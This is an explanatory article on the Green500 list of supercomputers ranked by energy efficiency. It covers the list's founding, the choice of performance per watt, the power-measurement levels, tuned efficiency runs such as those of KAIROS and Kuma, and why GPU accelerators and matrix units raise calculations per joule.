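# The Green500: ranking supercomputers by energy efficiency, and what it shows about computing per watt

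## What is the Green500, and why was it started?

The Green500 ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency. It reorders the machines on the TOP500, the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, by how many calculations each performs per second for every watt it draws. Wu-chun Feng and Kirk Cameron, computer scientists at Virginia Tech, published the first edition in November 2007, and new editions now come out every June and November alongside the TOP500. The first leader, an IBM machine in England, performed 0.357 billion calculations per second per watt, compared with 73.3 billion for KAIROS, a machine in Toulouse, France, that led the list in November 2026.

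### Speed, power and energy

Both lists use the same test program, High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a single very large dense system of linear equations, Ax = b. The program splits the matrix A into two triangular matrices, then finds x by substitution. Scogland, Subramaniam and Feng identify the splitting step as LU factorisation in *Emerging Trends on the Evolving Green500*. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a decimal point) per second. HPL requires double precision, or FP64, in which each number takes up 64 bits of memory. The highest speed a machine reaches on HPL is its Rmax, which is always below its theoretical peak.

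Supercomputers use two broad kinds of processor. A CPU is a general-purpose processor, while an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), carries out many simple calculations in parallel. Heterogeneous machines combine the two, and by November 2013 they filled the whole top ten of the Green500 (TOP500, 2013).

A watt is a unit of power, equal to one joule of energy per second. If an HPL run performs W calculations in T seconds and uses E joules, its speed is W/T and its average power is E/T, so speed divided by power is W/E. One gigaflop per watt (GF/W) is therefore one billion calculations per joule. BlueGene/L, the fastest machine in the world in TOP500's *November 2007* (2007), ran at 478.2 trillion FLOP/s and drew 2,329 kilowatts, which is 0.205 GF/W, or 205 million calculations per joule. The early lists mostly gave efficiency in megaflops per watt, which are thousandths of a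 GF/W.

### Machines built for speed alone

The idea for the Green500 goes back to 2001, when Feng was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, struggling to keep an overheating supercomputer with too many power-hungry processors running, according to eWeek's *Top 25 Most Energy Efficient Supercomputers*. He came to think that the field was measuring the wrong thing. His *Making a case for Efficient Supercomputing* compared a Cray C90 of 1991, which needed 500 kilowatts and 600 square feet of floor, with ASCI Q, a Los Alamos machine designed for 3,000 kilowatts and more than 21,000 square feet. Performance rose by a factor of nearly 2,000 between the two, but performance per watt rose only 300-fold and performance per square foot only 65-fold.

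Sharma, Hsu and Feng (2006) wrote in *Making a Case for a Green500 List* that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paid $8 million a year to power its supercomputers and another $6 million a year to cool them, and that the building that housed ASCI Q cost nearly $100 million. They also blamed heat for breakdowns. By a rule of thumb from microelectronics, the failure rate of a computing node doubles with every 10°C rise in temperature, and ASCI Q, with its 8,192 processors, ran for an average of only 6.5 hours between failures or interruptions. Their own table suggests that heat was not the only cause, though. ASCI White, which had the same number of processors, went from 5 hours between failures in 2001 to 40 hours in 2003, an improvement that the temperature rule alone can hardly explain.

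Feng's answer was Green Destiny, a 240-processor cluster that his team built in 2002 to fit in the space of a telephone booth. Its Transmeta processors had only about a quarter of the usual transistors and used software to do the work of the rest. They were weak at floating-point arithmetic, so the team rewrote part of that software and raised their performance by nearly 50 percent. At full load the cluster drew less than 5.2 kilowatts. Feng credited an upgraded version with 101 gigaflops on Linpack, a figure extrapolated from smaller configurations, at about 5 kilowatts. That is 20 megaflops per watt, compared with 5 for Japan's Earth Simulator, which was about 355 times as fast. Later accounts often give Green Destiny's power as 3.2 kilowatts, but that was its draw when idle and without disks.

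Green Destiny's reliability impressed people more than its speed. It stood in a dusty warehouse 7,400 feet above sea level, at 29 to 32°C, with no air conditioning, and Feng reported that it had never failed. The group's previous cluster, with 128 conventional processors, had broken down every week and taken half a day or more to diagnose and fix. Sharma and colleagues later reported that Green Destiny ran for 24 months without unscheduled downtime. The two machines differed in many ways besides temperature, so the comparison supports the link between heat and failure but does not measure it.

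Cameron came to the subject by studying how scientific programs use power, and he was concerned about the environment as well as the cost of electricity. In Live Science's *New List Ranks 'Green' Supercomputers*, he pointed out that wasted power can mean unnecessary carbon emissions where the electricity comes from coal. According to the same article, the list grew out of Feng and Cameron's shared observation that the speed new machines achieved in practice seemed to be levelling off while their theoretical peak speed and power consumption kept rising.

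### The choice of metric

A ranking needs a single metric, and in 2006 researchers did not agree on which one to use. One candidate was the energy-delay product (ED), a metric from circuit design that multiplies the energy E a job uses by the time D it takes, so a lower value is better. Variants such as ED² and ED³ give more weight to speed by raising the time to a higher power. Cameron and two co-authors had proposed a more flexible version with an adjustable weight, E^(1−∂) × D^(2(1+∂)), which approaches a pure measure of speed as ∂ approaches 1. Users could choose their own ∂, but a public list would have to use one value for everybody, and nobody had a principled way to choose it.

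Sharma and colleagues tried the candidates out on seven small clusters of four processors each, all running Linpack at the same problem size with a power meter attached. Three of them show what was at stake. (The energy column is power multiplied by time.)

| Cluster | Speed (gigaflops) | Power (watts) | Time (seconds) | Energy (kilojoules) | ED (million joule-seconds) | Megaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
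| Four 3.6 GHz Pentium 4 nodes | 19.55 | 713 | 316 | 225 | 71 | 27.4 |
| One node with four 2.0 GHz Opterons | 12.37 | 416 | 499 | 208 | 104 | 29.7 |
| Four 2.4 GHz Athlon64 nodes | 14.31 | 669 | 432 | 288 | 125 | 21.4 |

Performance per watt and the energy-delay product (ED) can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hardware. The Opteron node used 8 percent less energy than the Pentium cluster to do the same job but took 58 percent longer. It therefore ranks higher on performance per watt but lower on ED, ED² and ED³, and the gap widens as the exponent rises. The Athlon cluster came third of seven on every energy-delay product and sixth on performance per watt. When the experimenters slowed its processors from 2.4 to 2.0 GHz, performance per watt rose from 21.4 to 22.0 megaflops per watt, but speed fell by 14 percent and the energy-delay product got worse.

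Sharma and colleagues preferred performance per watt, calling it "a more balanced metric". This was a judgement about what to reward, since the measurements could only show that the rankings differ. Earlier work by Hsu and Feng gave them a better argument, because it had found that energy-delay products were biased towards massively parallel machines. If a machine doubles in size and the program scales perfectly, the job uses the same energy in half the time. The energy-delay product then halves although no component has become more efficient, while performance per watt stays the same.

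They then tried the metric on eight machines from the TOP500 of November 2005. They took power figures from presentations, data sheets and newspaper articles, and made an allowance for cooling. BlueGene/L stayed first, MareNostrum in Barcelona rose from fifth of the eight to second, and the Earth Simulator dropped from fourth to seventh. The public power data were poor. For ASCI Q, the paper contains one figure of 3,800 kilowatts and another of 6,000 before cooling, while Feng had earlier written 3,000.

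The founders acknowledged that their choice of metric was a compromise. In *Energy-Efficient Supercomputing Comes of Age with TOP500-Green500 Merge*, Feldman (2016) recounts that Feng wanted a perfect metric, methodology and benchmark until Jack Dongarra, who co-authors the TOP500, told him that none existed and that he should commit to a choice and expect criticism. In their instructions for the first entrants, *Power Measurement Tutorial for the Green500 List*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2007) also acknowledge that no ideal metric exists. They define performance per watt as Rmax divided by the average power during the run that produces Rmax. Both figures had to come from the same run because the ratio can change with the number of nodes in use, and a site might otherwise have measured its power on a smaller run that made its system look more efficient.

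One remaining worry was that small machines would have an advantage, because doubling a machine's processors usually less than doubles its Linpack speed but at least doubles its power use. Scogland and colleagues checked this against the first three years of data and found the effect weaker than expected. The 30 greenest machines had an average TOP500 rank of 76 in 2007, 123 in 2008, 162 in 2009 and 106 in 2010, and the world's fastest machine was among them in every year except 2009. But Feldman observed in 2016 that most of the greenest machines were fairly small custom systems from the bottom half of the TOP500.

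Performance per watt also faces a more basic objection, which follows from time cancelling out. *Towards Efficient Supercomputing* (Hsu, Kuehn and Poole, 2012) relays the criticism that the measure is an intensive quantity, like density, and so carries no information about size. It can rank technologies, but a cabinet and a hall full of identical cabinets may score the same. Chung-Hsing Hsu, who had helped found the Green500, and colleagues suggested keeping speed and efficiency as separate numbers and ranking one machine above another only if it is better on both. With the June 2011 data, this method produced a three-way tie for first place between the machines ranked 1, 5 and 109 on the TOP500. The result is arguably a fairer picture of the field, but it works poorly as a ranking.

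### From the first list to the merger

Feng suggested the idea in a keynote in April 2005, and the paper with Sharma and Hsu followed a year later. A website launched in September 2006 and drew comments from hundreds of people. The formal announcement came that November at the annual Supercomputing conference, which is why some histories give 2006 as the founding year. The first list appeared on 15 November 2007, at the next year's conference in Reno, Nevada.

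According to Virginia Tech's *Inaugural Green500 List* (2007), more than 200 of the 500 sites supplied measured power. The team estimated peak power for the rest from the machines' specifications and ranked both groups together. This put machines with estimated power at a disadvantage, because a computer's rated power is usually well above what it draws in practice. McCann and Cader's *Power, Cooling and Energy Consumption for Petascale and Beyond* (2007) reproduces a slide by Feng in which one machine rises 70 places once a measurement replaces the estimate. Several important owners and makers, including US Department of Energy laboratories and the manufacturer SGI, had missed the deadline, so their machines were ranked on estimates. The organisers had advised against comparing measured with estimated values, although their own list did so.

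Virginia Tech responded with a revised edition of the Green500. It invited sites to submit power figures by 18 February 2008. The speeds would stay the same as in November 2007, so only the power data would change (Virginia Tech, 2008). The revised edition came out that same month, and the third edition followed in the summer.

The first Green500 list dates from November 2007, though some later papers wrongly give 2009 or 2013. Feng and Cameron described the list in the December 2007 issue of the magazine *IEEE Computer*, under the title *The Green500 List: Encouraging Sustainable Computing*. R&D World lists 18 editions from November 2007 to November 2015, including an extra one in February 2008. This matches the organisers' count, in which the June 2016 list is the nineteenth.

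Coverage of measured power improved slowly. The TOP500 began publishing its own power figures in June 2008. That November, 276 sites sent measurements to the Green500, 19.5 percent more than in June, according to Redmond Magazine's *IBM-Based Systems Top List of Greenest Supercomputers* (2008). Two years later, the number was 272. The Green500 team was still deriving the other 228 figures itself, and users were asking for a formal explanation of how it did so.

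Meanwhile the organisers experimented. In 2009 they added three side lists, each in answer to a complaint:

- The Little Green500 admitted machines too slow for the TOP500.
- The Open Green500 lifted the ban on mixed precision, so that a solver could do part of its work on shorter numbers than FP64.
- The HPCC Green500 replaced Linpack with the HPC Challenge suite, seven benchmarks that also exercise memory and network.

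Scogland and colleagues reported on how these lists had fared after a year. The Little list had done best, with 402 measured machines, and in June 2010 its leader was more efficient than any machine on the main list. The Open list had by then become part of it. The HPCC list had so few entries that the organisers never displayed it on their website. Critics had reasonable objections to what Linpack leaves out, but few sites were willing to do the extra work of running and tuning the HPCC suite, which was especially laborious on heterogeneous machines. The suite also yields many separate numbers, with no obvious way to combine them into a rank.

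The last big change came in 2016, when the TOP500 team announced on 6 May that the Green500 would become part of its project. Some accounts wrongly date this to 2014, but insideHPC's *Submissions Open for Newly Merged TOP500 and Green500* (2016) carried the news that month. The two rankings stayed separate but began to share one online form for collecting data and one set of rules for reporting power. Previously, the TOP500 had tracked energy use by a somewhat different method. The ISC Group, which promotes the TOP500, took over the Green500 website, while Feng's team continued to check and approve the power figures. Feng hoped that a single form would persuade more sites to measure their power use.

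## How is a machine's efficiency measured, and how comparable are the figures?

The TOP500 and the Green500 use the same rules for measuring power, from the Energy Efficient High Performance Computing (EE HPC) Working Group, whose members come from government agencies, industry and universities. The group's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* sets three grades of measurement, Levels 1, 2 and 3. A submission must meet every requirement of a level to earn it.

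### From a benchmark run to gigaflops per watt

A site runs HPL on all of its compute nodes, each a server with its own processors and memory. HPL fills a matrix with random numbers, solves the system of equations and checks the answer, but it times only the solving. This timed period, called the core phase, must last at least a minute. The power figure must cover the same period so that dividing speed by power gives calculations per joule.

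Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ operations, so a machine's published problem size and speed give the length of its core phase. KAIROS took about six minutes to solve 1.2 million equations at full speed. JUPITER, a German machine that ranks fifth on the TOP500, took a little over two hours to solve 22.5 million.

Power should be measured where the computer receives electricity from the building, before the power supplies convert it. A site that measures after that point has to add the conversion losses. Few sites can meter a whole machine separately from everything around it, so Levels 1 and 2 let them meter some of the nodes and scale up. A site that meters a quarter of its nodes multiplies the result by four. If the machine has several types of node, the site scales each type separately.

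| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute nodes metered | All; or at least 40 kW; or the largest of 1/10 of the system, 2 kW and 15 nodes | All, or the largest of 1/8 of the nodes, 10 kW and 15 nodes | All |
| Period | Core phase | Core phase and full run | Core phase and full run |
| Type of reading | Power, at least once a second | Power, at least once a second | Energy, added up continuously |
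| Network | Measured or estimated | Measured or estimated | Measured |
| Storage and control nodes that the run uses | Optional | Measured or estimated | Measured |
| Permitted meter error | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The power measurement must include the network at every level, and storage at Levels 2 and 3 if the benchmark uses it. At those two levels it must also include cooling that is part of the computer, such as fans and self-contained liquid cooling. The building's cooling plant need not be included. A site that estimates a component's power must use the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications, so estimating gives it no advantage.

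A site must also pick the metered nodes at random, without looking for ones that use less power or swapping in more efficient parts. It may not subtract the power of idle components in the metered racks, such as GPUs that HPL doesn't use. The sample can still be very small. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* entry lists a Level 1 measurement and a power of 15,794 kW, so metering 40 kW, about 1/395 of the total, would have been enough.

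### How the rules became stricter

*Understanding Power Measurement Implications in the Green500 List* (Subramaniam and Feng, 2010) tested whether it matters when a site measures power during a run. Subramaniam and Feng ran HPL on a single server and on a cluster of eight, taking a reading every second. The single server drew between 245 and 330 watts over the run, and a node of the cluster drew between 280 and 395. Power was lower while the program filled the matrix and while it checked the answer. Even during the solving, the processors have less to do as the unprocessed part of the matrix shrinks. Subramaniam and Feng concluded that only the average over the run is a fair measure.

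Until about the end of 2015, Level 1 allowed sites to measure power over just 20 percent of the core phase, anywhere within its middle 80 percent. This had little effect on accuracy for older machines. In *Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements*, Scogland, Azose and colleagues compared the first and last fifths of the core phase on four systems. On Colosse, a Canadian machine without GPUs, power in both fifths was within 0.25 percent of the average. On Piz Daint, a Swiss GPU machine, power fell from 873.8 kW in the first fifth to 698.4 kW in the last, and on L-CSC, a German GPU cluster that was then first on the Green500, it fell from 63.9 to 46.8 kW. GPU machines usually keep the matrix in the GPUs' own memory, which limits its size, so their runs are short and the decline in power at the end takes up a larger share of them.

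A site could exploit this by measuring late. The operators of TSUBAME-KFC, a Japanese machine, cut their reported power on the November 2013 list by 10.9 percent by choosing the best interval. A year later, L-CSC's team calculated that it could have improved its own result by 23.9 percent. L-CSC's lead over the third-place machine was less than 20 percent, so the choice of interval could have decided the top positions.

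Scogland and colleagues also examined how much power differs between nodes that are supposed to be identical. On six systems, the standard deviation σ was between 1.5 and 2.8 percent of the mean μ. For a large machine, the number of nodes n needed to estimate the mean to within a fraction λ, with 95 percent confidence, is

n ≈ (1.96/λ × σ/μ)².

If the standard deviation of power across nodes is 2 percent of the mean and the target error is 1 percent, 16 nodes need to be metered, almost regardless of the machine's size. The rule at the time, which was to meter 1/64 of the nodes, was therefore too lax for small machines and needlessly strict for large ones. It required metering four nodes on a machine with 210, for an error of up to 3.2 percent, and 292 nodes on a machine with 18,688, for an error of only 0.2 percent.

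The paper's abstract attributes errors of 10 to 15 percent to small samples, far more than the formula gives for nodes chosen at random. But a site that chose its nodes deliberately might get a better figure than random selection would give. Manufacturers set a slightly different voltage for each GPU, which software can read, so L-CSC's operators could have picked the nodes with the lowest voltages. The fans made an even bigger difference than the chips, because their power varied by over 100 watts per node with temperature and load.

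What a site includes in its measurement can change the efficiency figure as much as timing does. *A Power-Measurement Methodology for Large-Scale, High-Performance Computing*, by Scogland, Steffen and colleagues, applied all three levels to one HPL run of nearly twelve hours on SuperMUC, a 9,288-node machine at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Level 1, based on eight nodes, gave 1,055 megaflops per watt. Level 2, based on one rack of 74 nodes plus the network, gave 1,011 for the full run and 917 for the core phase. Level 3 gave 887 for the full run and 855 for the core phase.

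*Re-Visiting Power Measurement for the Green500* (Scogland, 2014) put the gap between Level 1 and this form of Level 2 at about 4 percent. That compares a core-phase figure with a full-run figure, which includes low-power stretches at the start and finish. Over the core phase alone, Level 2 was 13 percent below Level 1, and Level 3 was 19 percent below Level 1. Level 3 added storage, login nodes, pumps, heat exchangers and losses in power distribution. It also used a meter accurate to 0.5 percent rather than 5 percent, so part of the gap may be meter error.

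Scogland proposed that Level 1 measurements should cover the entire core phase, at least 1/16 of the machine, and the network, which sites increasingly reported as drawing 10 to 20 percent of total power. The working group adopted the core-phase and network requirements and raised the minimum portion of the machine to the present 1/10 or 15 nodes, with 40 kW as an alternative. On the November 2014 list, 28 submissions used Level 1 and six used a higher level, while 233 entries relied on derived figures, much as many entries did in 2007.

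Level 1 still allows a meter error of up to 5 percent. The three leading machines all have Level 1 measurements, and KAIROS, in first place, is only 3.3 percent ahead of ROMEO-2025, in second. If their meters were only as accurate as the rules require, measurement error could have determined which of the two ranks first.

### Why KAIROS's figures do not divide

For many machines, readers can check the listed efficiency by dividing performance by power. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500, reached 2,198.4 petaflops at 42,220 kW on the June 2026 list. That works out to 52.07 gigaflops per watt (GF/W), which matches the TOP500 figure. The same calculation for KAIROS, with 3.05 petaflops and 46 kW, gives about 66 GF/W, but its listed efficiency is 73.28 GF/W.

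The listed efficiency for KAIROS comes from a second run. The machine's TOP500 entry gives 3.05 petaflops at 46.18 kW for one run and 2.45 petaflops at 33.46 kW for an "optimized" run. Dividing the second pair gives 73.2 gigaflops per watt, which matches the listed figure apart from rounding. The optimized run was 20 percent slower but used 28 percent less power, so its efficiency was 11 percent higher.

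The founders' 2007 instructions required both speed and power to come from the run that produced Rmax. In June 2010, the Green500 also began to accept slower runs, as long as they used every core, according to Subramaniam and Feng. Their own tests showed little benefit from running slower. On a single server, the best setting was less than 1 percent more efficient than full speed, and on a cluster, full speed was the most efficient. They expected larger machines to benefit more.

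Some machines now benefit a great deal from not having to use their full-speed run. Capella, in Dresden, is sixth on the June 2026 list with 68.05 GF/W, but its Rmax divided by its listed power is only 54.1 GF/W, which would put it around 41st. KAIROS would lose first place if every machine had to use its full-speed run. Portage, which has AMD processors and belongs to its manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, would lead with 66.3 GF/W, unless Otus in Paderborn, for which the list gives no power figure, did better. Günsch reported in *Green500* that the top ten stayed the same in November 2026.

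### Tuning Kuma

Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green 500*, describe how one site chose separate runs for the TOP500 and the Green500. Kuma, at the Swiss university EPFL in Lausanne, has 84 nodes with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each, and 80 of the nodes were working during the measurements. For the November 2024 list, the team measured at Level 2, using the power distribution units in the racks, and tried three power limits per GPU. At 700 watts, Kuma reached 11.95 petaflops and 43.6 gigaflops per watt (GF/W). At 500 watts, it ran only 2 percent slower and reached 55.0 GF/W. At 350 watts, speed fell to 8.85 petaflops and efficiency to 53.0 GF/W. The team submitted the 700-watt run to the TOP500 and the 500-watt run to the Green500.

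Kuma was slower than expected, so the team ran HPL 40 times on every node. Healthy nodes sustained about 189 teraflops, but several others slowed down after two or three consecutive runs. The cause was defective thermal pads, which carry heat away from the GPUs. After the vendor replaced them, nearly all the affected nodes recovered.

The team then prepared a Level 3 measurement for the November 2025 list. It installed four power meters on the electrical rails above the racks and set their clocks by hand because the meters had no network connection. It also tested power limits from 200 to 700 watts in steps of 50 watts or less. The most efficient limit was 450 watts, which gave 10.99 petaflops and 52.98 GF/W, compared with 12.31 petaflops and 42.17 GF/W at 700 watts. The lower limit reduced speed by 11 percent and energy use by 20 percent.

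Kuma ranked 46th on the June 2026 list with its stricter Level 3 measurement, but its earlier Level 2 result would have put it 41st. At the 700-watt limit, measured power was 6 percent higher than in 2024, while speed was only 3 percent higher. Richart and colleagues attribute the higher readings to cooling fans and other equipment on the same rails, and to differences between the instruments. The Green500 ranks all levels together, although Scogland, Steffen and colleagues had advised ranking each level separately.

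Kuma also shows that the most efficient setting is not always the best for the climate. The team estimated that making, transporting and disposing of the cluster causes emissions equivalent to 387 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A slower machine spreads these emissions over fewer calculations in its lifetime. With Switzerland's low-carbon electricity and a life of six years, a limit of 500 watts instead of 450 gave the most calculations per gram of carbon dioxide. This estimate also includes the data centre's cooling and other overheads, which the Green500 leaves out and which add 30 percent to the computers' electricity use.

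### The same chip, from 38 to 73 gigaflops per watt

All the machines in this table use Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package. The first seven also use BullSequana XH3000 cabinets and the same type of network. The full-speed column is Rmax divided by the power drawn during that run.

| Machine | Cores | Full speed (GF/W) | Tuned run (GF/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 13,056 | 66.0 | 73.3 |
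| JEDI | 19,584 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| Levante GPU extension | 35,904 | 61.5 | 69.4 |
| ROMEO-2025 | 47,328 | 61.6 | 70.9 |
| Santos Dumont | 68,064 | 45.8 | – |
| JETI | 391,680 | 63.4 | 68.0 |
| JUPITER | 4,801,344 | 63.3 | – |
| Miyabi-G | 221,952 | 47.6 | – |
| Tigris | 31,296 | 38.2 | – |

The Green500 lists KAIROS at 73.28 gigaflops per watt and JUPITER at 63.32, which is 14 percent less. Most of this gap comes from tuning, because JUPITER's entry, unlike KAIROS's, has no separate run optimized for efficiency. When both run at full speed, JUPITER is only 4 percent less efficient than KAIROS, although it has 368 times as many cores.

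Size has some effect on efficiency, and TOP500 (2026) acknowledges that small machines have had an advantage over larger ones with the same technology. Nodes in a large machine spend more time waiting for data from each other, and they draw power while they wait. The cleanest comparison is between JEDI and JETI, which the Jülich research centre installed in 2024, before JUPITER. JETI has exactly 20 times as many cores as JEDI. It was 5 percent less efficient at full speed and 6 percent less efficient in the tuned runs, based on TOP500's figures for JEDI and its *JETI* entry.

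TOP500 also says ROMEO-2025 is less efficient than KAIROS because it is larger. This may be right, but size does not explain why the next system on the list, the Levante extension in Hamburg, ranks below ROMEO-2025. The Levante extension is smaller but was less efficient in its tuned run, with 5.33 petaflops at 76.83 kW (TOP500, *Levante GPU extension*), compared with 8.41 petaflops at 118.64 kW for ROMEO-2025 (TOP500, *ROMEO-2025*).

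The weakest results in the table have little to do with size. Santos Dumont, in Brazil, has the same design as KAIROS and far fewer cores than JUPITER, but reaches only 45.8 GF/W. Tigris, at the Rochester Institute of Technology in the United States, is smaller than the Levante extension and reaches 38.2 GF/W. Differences in cabinets, networks, software and power settings could all contribute, but the published figures don't show how much each does. Miyabi-G, in Japan, runs 10 percent slower per core than KAIROS at full speed and draws 25 percent more power per core. TOP500 lists Miyabi-G's power measurement as Level 3, so some of the extra power may go to equipment that a Level 1 measurement can omit.

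Sites also decide what counts as a machine. The Levante extension occupies a single rack and is part of a larger computer, but it has its own entry as a standalone system, according to DKRZ, the German climate computing centre that runs it. KAIROS's entry covers only the part with GPUs. *KAIROS* (2025), a presentation by CALMIP, the centre that operates the machine, gives the complete system a theoretical peak of 4.77 petaflops and a power draw of 186 kW under HPL, about four times the power in the Green500 entry. At 186 kW, even the theoretical peak would give no more than 25.6 GF/W.

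## How much has computing per watt improved, and what produced the gains?

The efficiency of the Green500's leading machine rose about 205-fold between November 2007 and November 2026. Almost all of the gain came before mid-2022. The table lists eleven of the leaders, each with an edition in which it ranked first.

| Edition | Leader | Processors | GF/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Blue Gene/P, England | IBM low-power CPUs | 0.357 |
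| November 2012 | Beacon, United States | Intel CPUs and Xeon Phi accelerators | 2.50 |
| June 2013 | Eurora, Italy | Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs | 3.21 |
| November 2014 | L-CSC, Germany | Intel CPUs and AMD GPUs | 5.27 |
| June 2015 | Shoubu, Japan | Intel CPUs and PEZY-SC accelerators | 7.03 |
| June 2017 | TSUBAME3.0, Japan | Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs | 14.11 |
| November 2021 | MN-3, Japan | Intel CPUs and MN-Core accelerators | 39.38 |
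| June 2022 | Frontier TDS, United States | AMD CPUs and GPUs | 62.68 |
| November 2023 | Henri, United States | Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs | 65.40 |
| June 2024 | JEDI, Germany | Nvidia GH200 (CPU and GPU) | 72.73 |
| November 2025 | KAIROS, France | Nvidia GH200 (CPU and GPU) | 73.28 |

KAIROS became the new leader in November 2025 (TOP500, 2025) and still led a year later. According to *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026), the June 2026 edition was the first in the list's history with no change in the top ten.

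### The pace before and after 2022

For the first fifteen years of the list, the leader's efficiency doubled about every two years, as is commonly claimed of supercomputers. It rose ninefold from November 2007 to June 2013, doubling every 1.8 years, and 19.5-fold from then to June 2022, doubling every 2.1 years. But it rose 17 percent between June 2022 and November 2025, and has not risen since. At the average rate since June 2022, doubling would take about 20 years. If efficiency had kept doubling every two years after June 2022, the leader in November 2026 would have reached about 290 GF/W, four times KAIROS's figure.

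Choosing June 2022 as the dividing line somewhat exaggerates the slowdown, because Frontier TDS, a small test version of the Frontier supercomputer, was 59 percent more efficient than MN-3, the leader seven months earlier. Measuring from MN-3 instead gives a doubling time of 5.6 years up to November 2026, which is still far longer than before. In June 2026, four years after it led the list, Frontier TDS ranked 20th and was only 14 percent less efficient than KAIROS.

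The top efficiency on the Green500 rose 14.5-fold, from 4.5 GF/W in late 2013 to 65.39 GF/W in 2023. Koomey's law, the observation that calculations per joule double about every 18 months, would have meant about a hundredfold increase. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison and concluded that the top efficiency had stagnated. A year earlier, in *Green HPC* (2024), the same researchers had thought that GPUs and a growing interest in efficiency were bringing the leaders back to Koomey's pace.

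Two possible causes are that newer AI chips devote less of their circuitry to FP64 and that few new machines are joining the list. TOP500 (2026) counted 27 newcomers in November 2026, the fewest ever.

The top figure could fall soon, because KAIROS is close to dropping off the TOP500. The speed needed to make the list rose 7.3 percent between June and November 2026, to 2.857 petaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Another rise of the same size would exclude KAIROS, which runs at 3.05 petaflops. ROMEO-2025 would then lead with 70.9 GF/W, unless a more efficient machine joined.

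### The leaders and the rest of the list

The average efficiency of a large group of machines represents the field better than the efficiency of one small machine. In the 2013 paper *Trends in Energy-Efficient Computing*, Subramaniam, Saunders and colleagues (the list's makers and an Intel engineer) fitted straight lines to such averages from June 2009 to November 2012. The average for the five most efficient machines rose by 0.287 GF/W per edition, compared with 0.149 GF/W for the hundred most efficient. They concluded that the gap between the leaders and the rest was widening.

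The relative gap between the top five systems and the top hundred has narrowed since November 2012. The top five then averaged 2.24 GF/W, twice the 1.10 GF/W that the trend line gives for the top hundred. In June 2026, the top five averaged 70.1 GF/W, 1.4 times the top hundred's average of 50.6 GF/W. Over those years, the top five doubled their efficiency every 2.7 years and the top hundred every 2.5 years.

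The top hundred machines make up only a fifth of the list, and the lowest-ranked of them, Perlmutter in California, reaches 26.9 GF/W. Across the ranked machines more broadly, Benhari and colleagues found that average calculations per kilogram of carbon dioxide had doubled every 2.83 years since 2014. Electricity also became cleaner in many countries over that period, so the machines' energy efficiency must have improved more slowly. Cozma reports that the field became more efficient in the first half of 2026 as older machines were retired, without any progress at the top.

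### Why accelerators use less energy per calculation

ServerNews reports that 291 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 TOP500 had accelerators, up from 275 in June. Accelerators are even more common among the most efficient machines, and in June 2026 all but one of the top hundred on the Green500 had them. Benhari and colleagues found in 2024 that the best accelerated machines were about ten times as efficient as the best CPU-only ones, and that the gap was growing.

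This gap was much smaller in 2012. Accelerated machines held the first four places that November, but the next six were IBM Blue Gene/Q systems, which used custom low-power CPUs. The best of these was 16 percent less efficient than the leader.

GPUs get part of their advantage from using less energy for control. To multiply two numbers, a processor must fetch an instruction, decode it, find the numbers and move them to an arithmetic unit. A conventional CPU also has a lot of circuitry for predicting which instructions come next and for reordering them, because it is designed to run a varied sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU sends the same instruction to many simple arithmetic units at once, which spreads the energy used for control over many calculations. This suits HPL, which repeats the same few operations on a huge matrix.

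Matrix units perform more multiplications than vector units for each number they load, because they reuse the numbers. Suppose a processor loads two rows of eight numbers. A vector instruction multiplies each number in the first row by the number in the same position in the second, for a total of eight multiplications. A matrix instruction multiplies every number in the first row by every number in the second, for a total of 64.

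Another part of the advantage comes from lower clock speeds and voltages. The power that a chip uses for switching its transistors is roughly

P ≈ C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance that the chip switches, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Lowering the frequency alone saves no energy per calculation, because speed and power fall together. But slower circuits can also run at a lower voltage. If a chip's frequency falls by 20 percent and its voltage by 10 percent, its power falls by 35 percent, and it performs 23 percent more calculations per joule. An accelerator makes up for the lost speed with a larger number of arithmetic units.

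Running a chip more slowly improves efficiency only up to a point, because transistors leak current even when they are not switching, and fans and memory draw power however slowly the chip runs. This helps explain why the Swiss machine Kuma was less efficient with its GPUs capped at 350 watts than at 500.

Moving data shorter distances also saves energy. Sending a number across a circuit board takes much more energy than moving it within a chip's package, so most modern accelerators have stacks of fast memory right beside the processor.

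Finer manufacturing helps too, because smaller transistors need less charge to switch. But Subramaniam and colleagues found that before 2010, the ten most efficient machines had chips with larger features, on average, than the rest of the list. Their advantage therefore came from design. From 2010 on, the leaders also had finer chips, which made the two effects hard to separate. In June 2026, the best machine using Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, reached 36.7 GF/W, while the best using its successor, the H100, reached 68.2. The H100 has smaller transistors, but Nvidia also redesigned its arithmetic units.

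### LineShine, an efficient machine without GPUs

LineShine, the leader of the TOP500, is the only machine without accelerators in the top hundred of the June 2026 Green500. It ranked 50th at 52 GF/W, ahead of many machines with H100s. An earlier CPU-only machine, a prototype of Japan's Fugaku, led the Green500 in November 2019 at 16.9 GF/W.

*CerebroSim* (2026), a paper about a brain simulator that runs on LineShine, describes the machine as 22,680 nodes with two LX2 processors each. Each LX2 has 304 Arm cores, from the processor family that most phones use. Cozma gives the chip's clock frequency as 1.55 GHz, lower than that of most server CPUs, and its power as 690 watts.

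Most of the LX2's speed comes from a matrix unit in each core. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) explains that the unit multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another and adds the results to a running total in a square block of storage. With eight FP64 numbers in each vector, this makes 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. The chip's peak speed is therefore

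304 cores × 1.55 billion cycles per second × 128 operations = 60.3 trillion FLOP/s.

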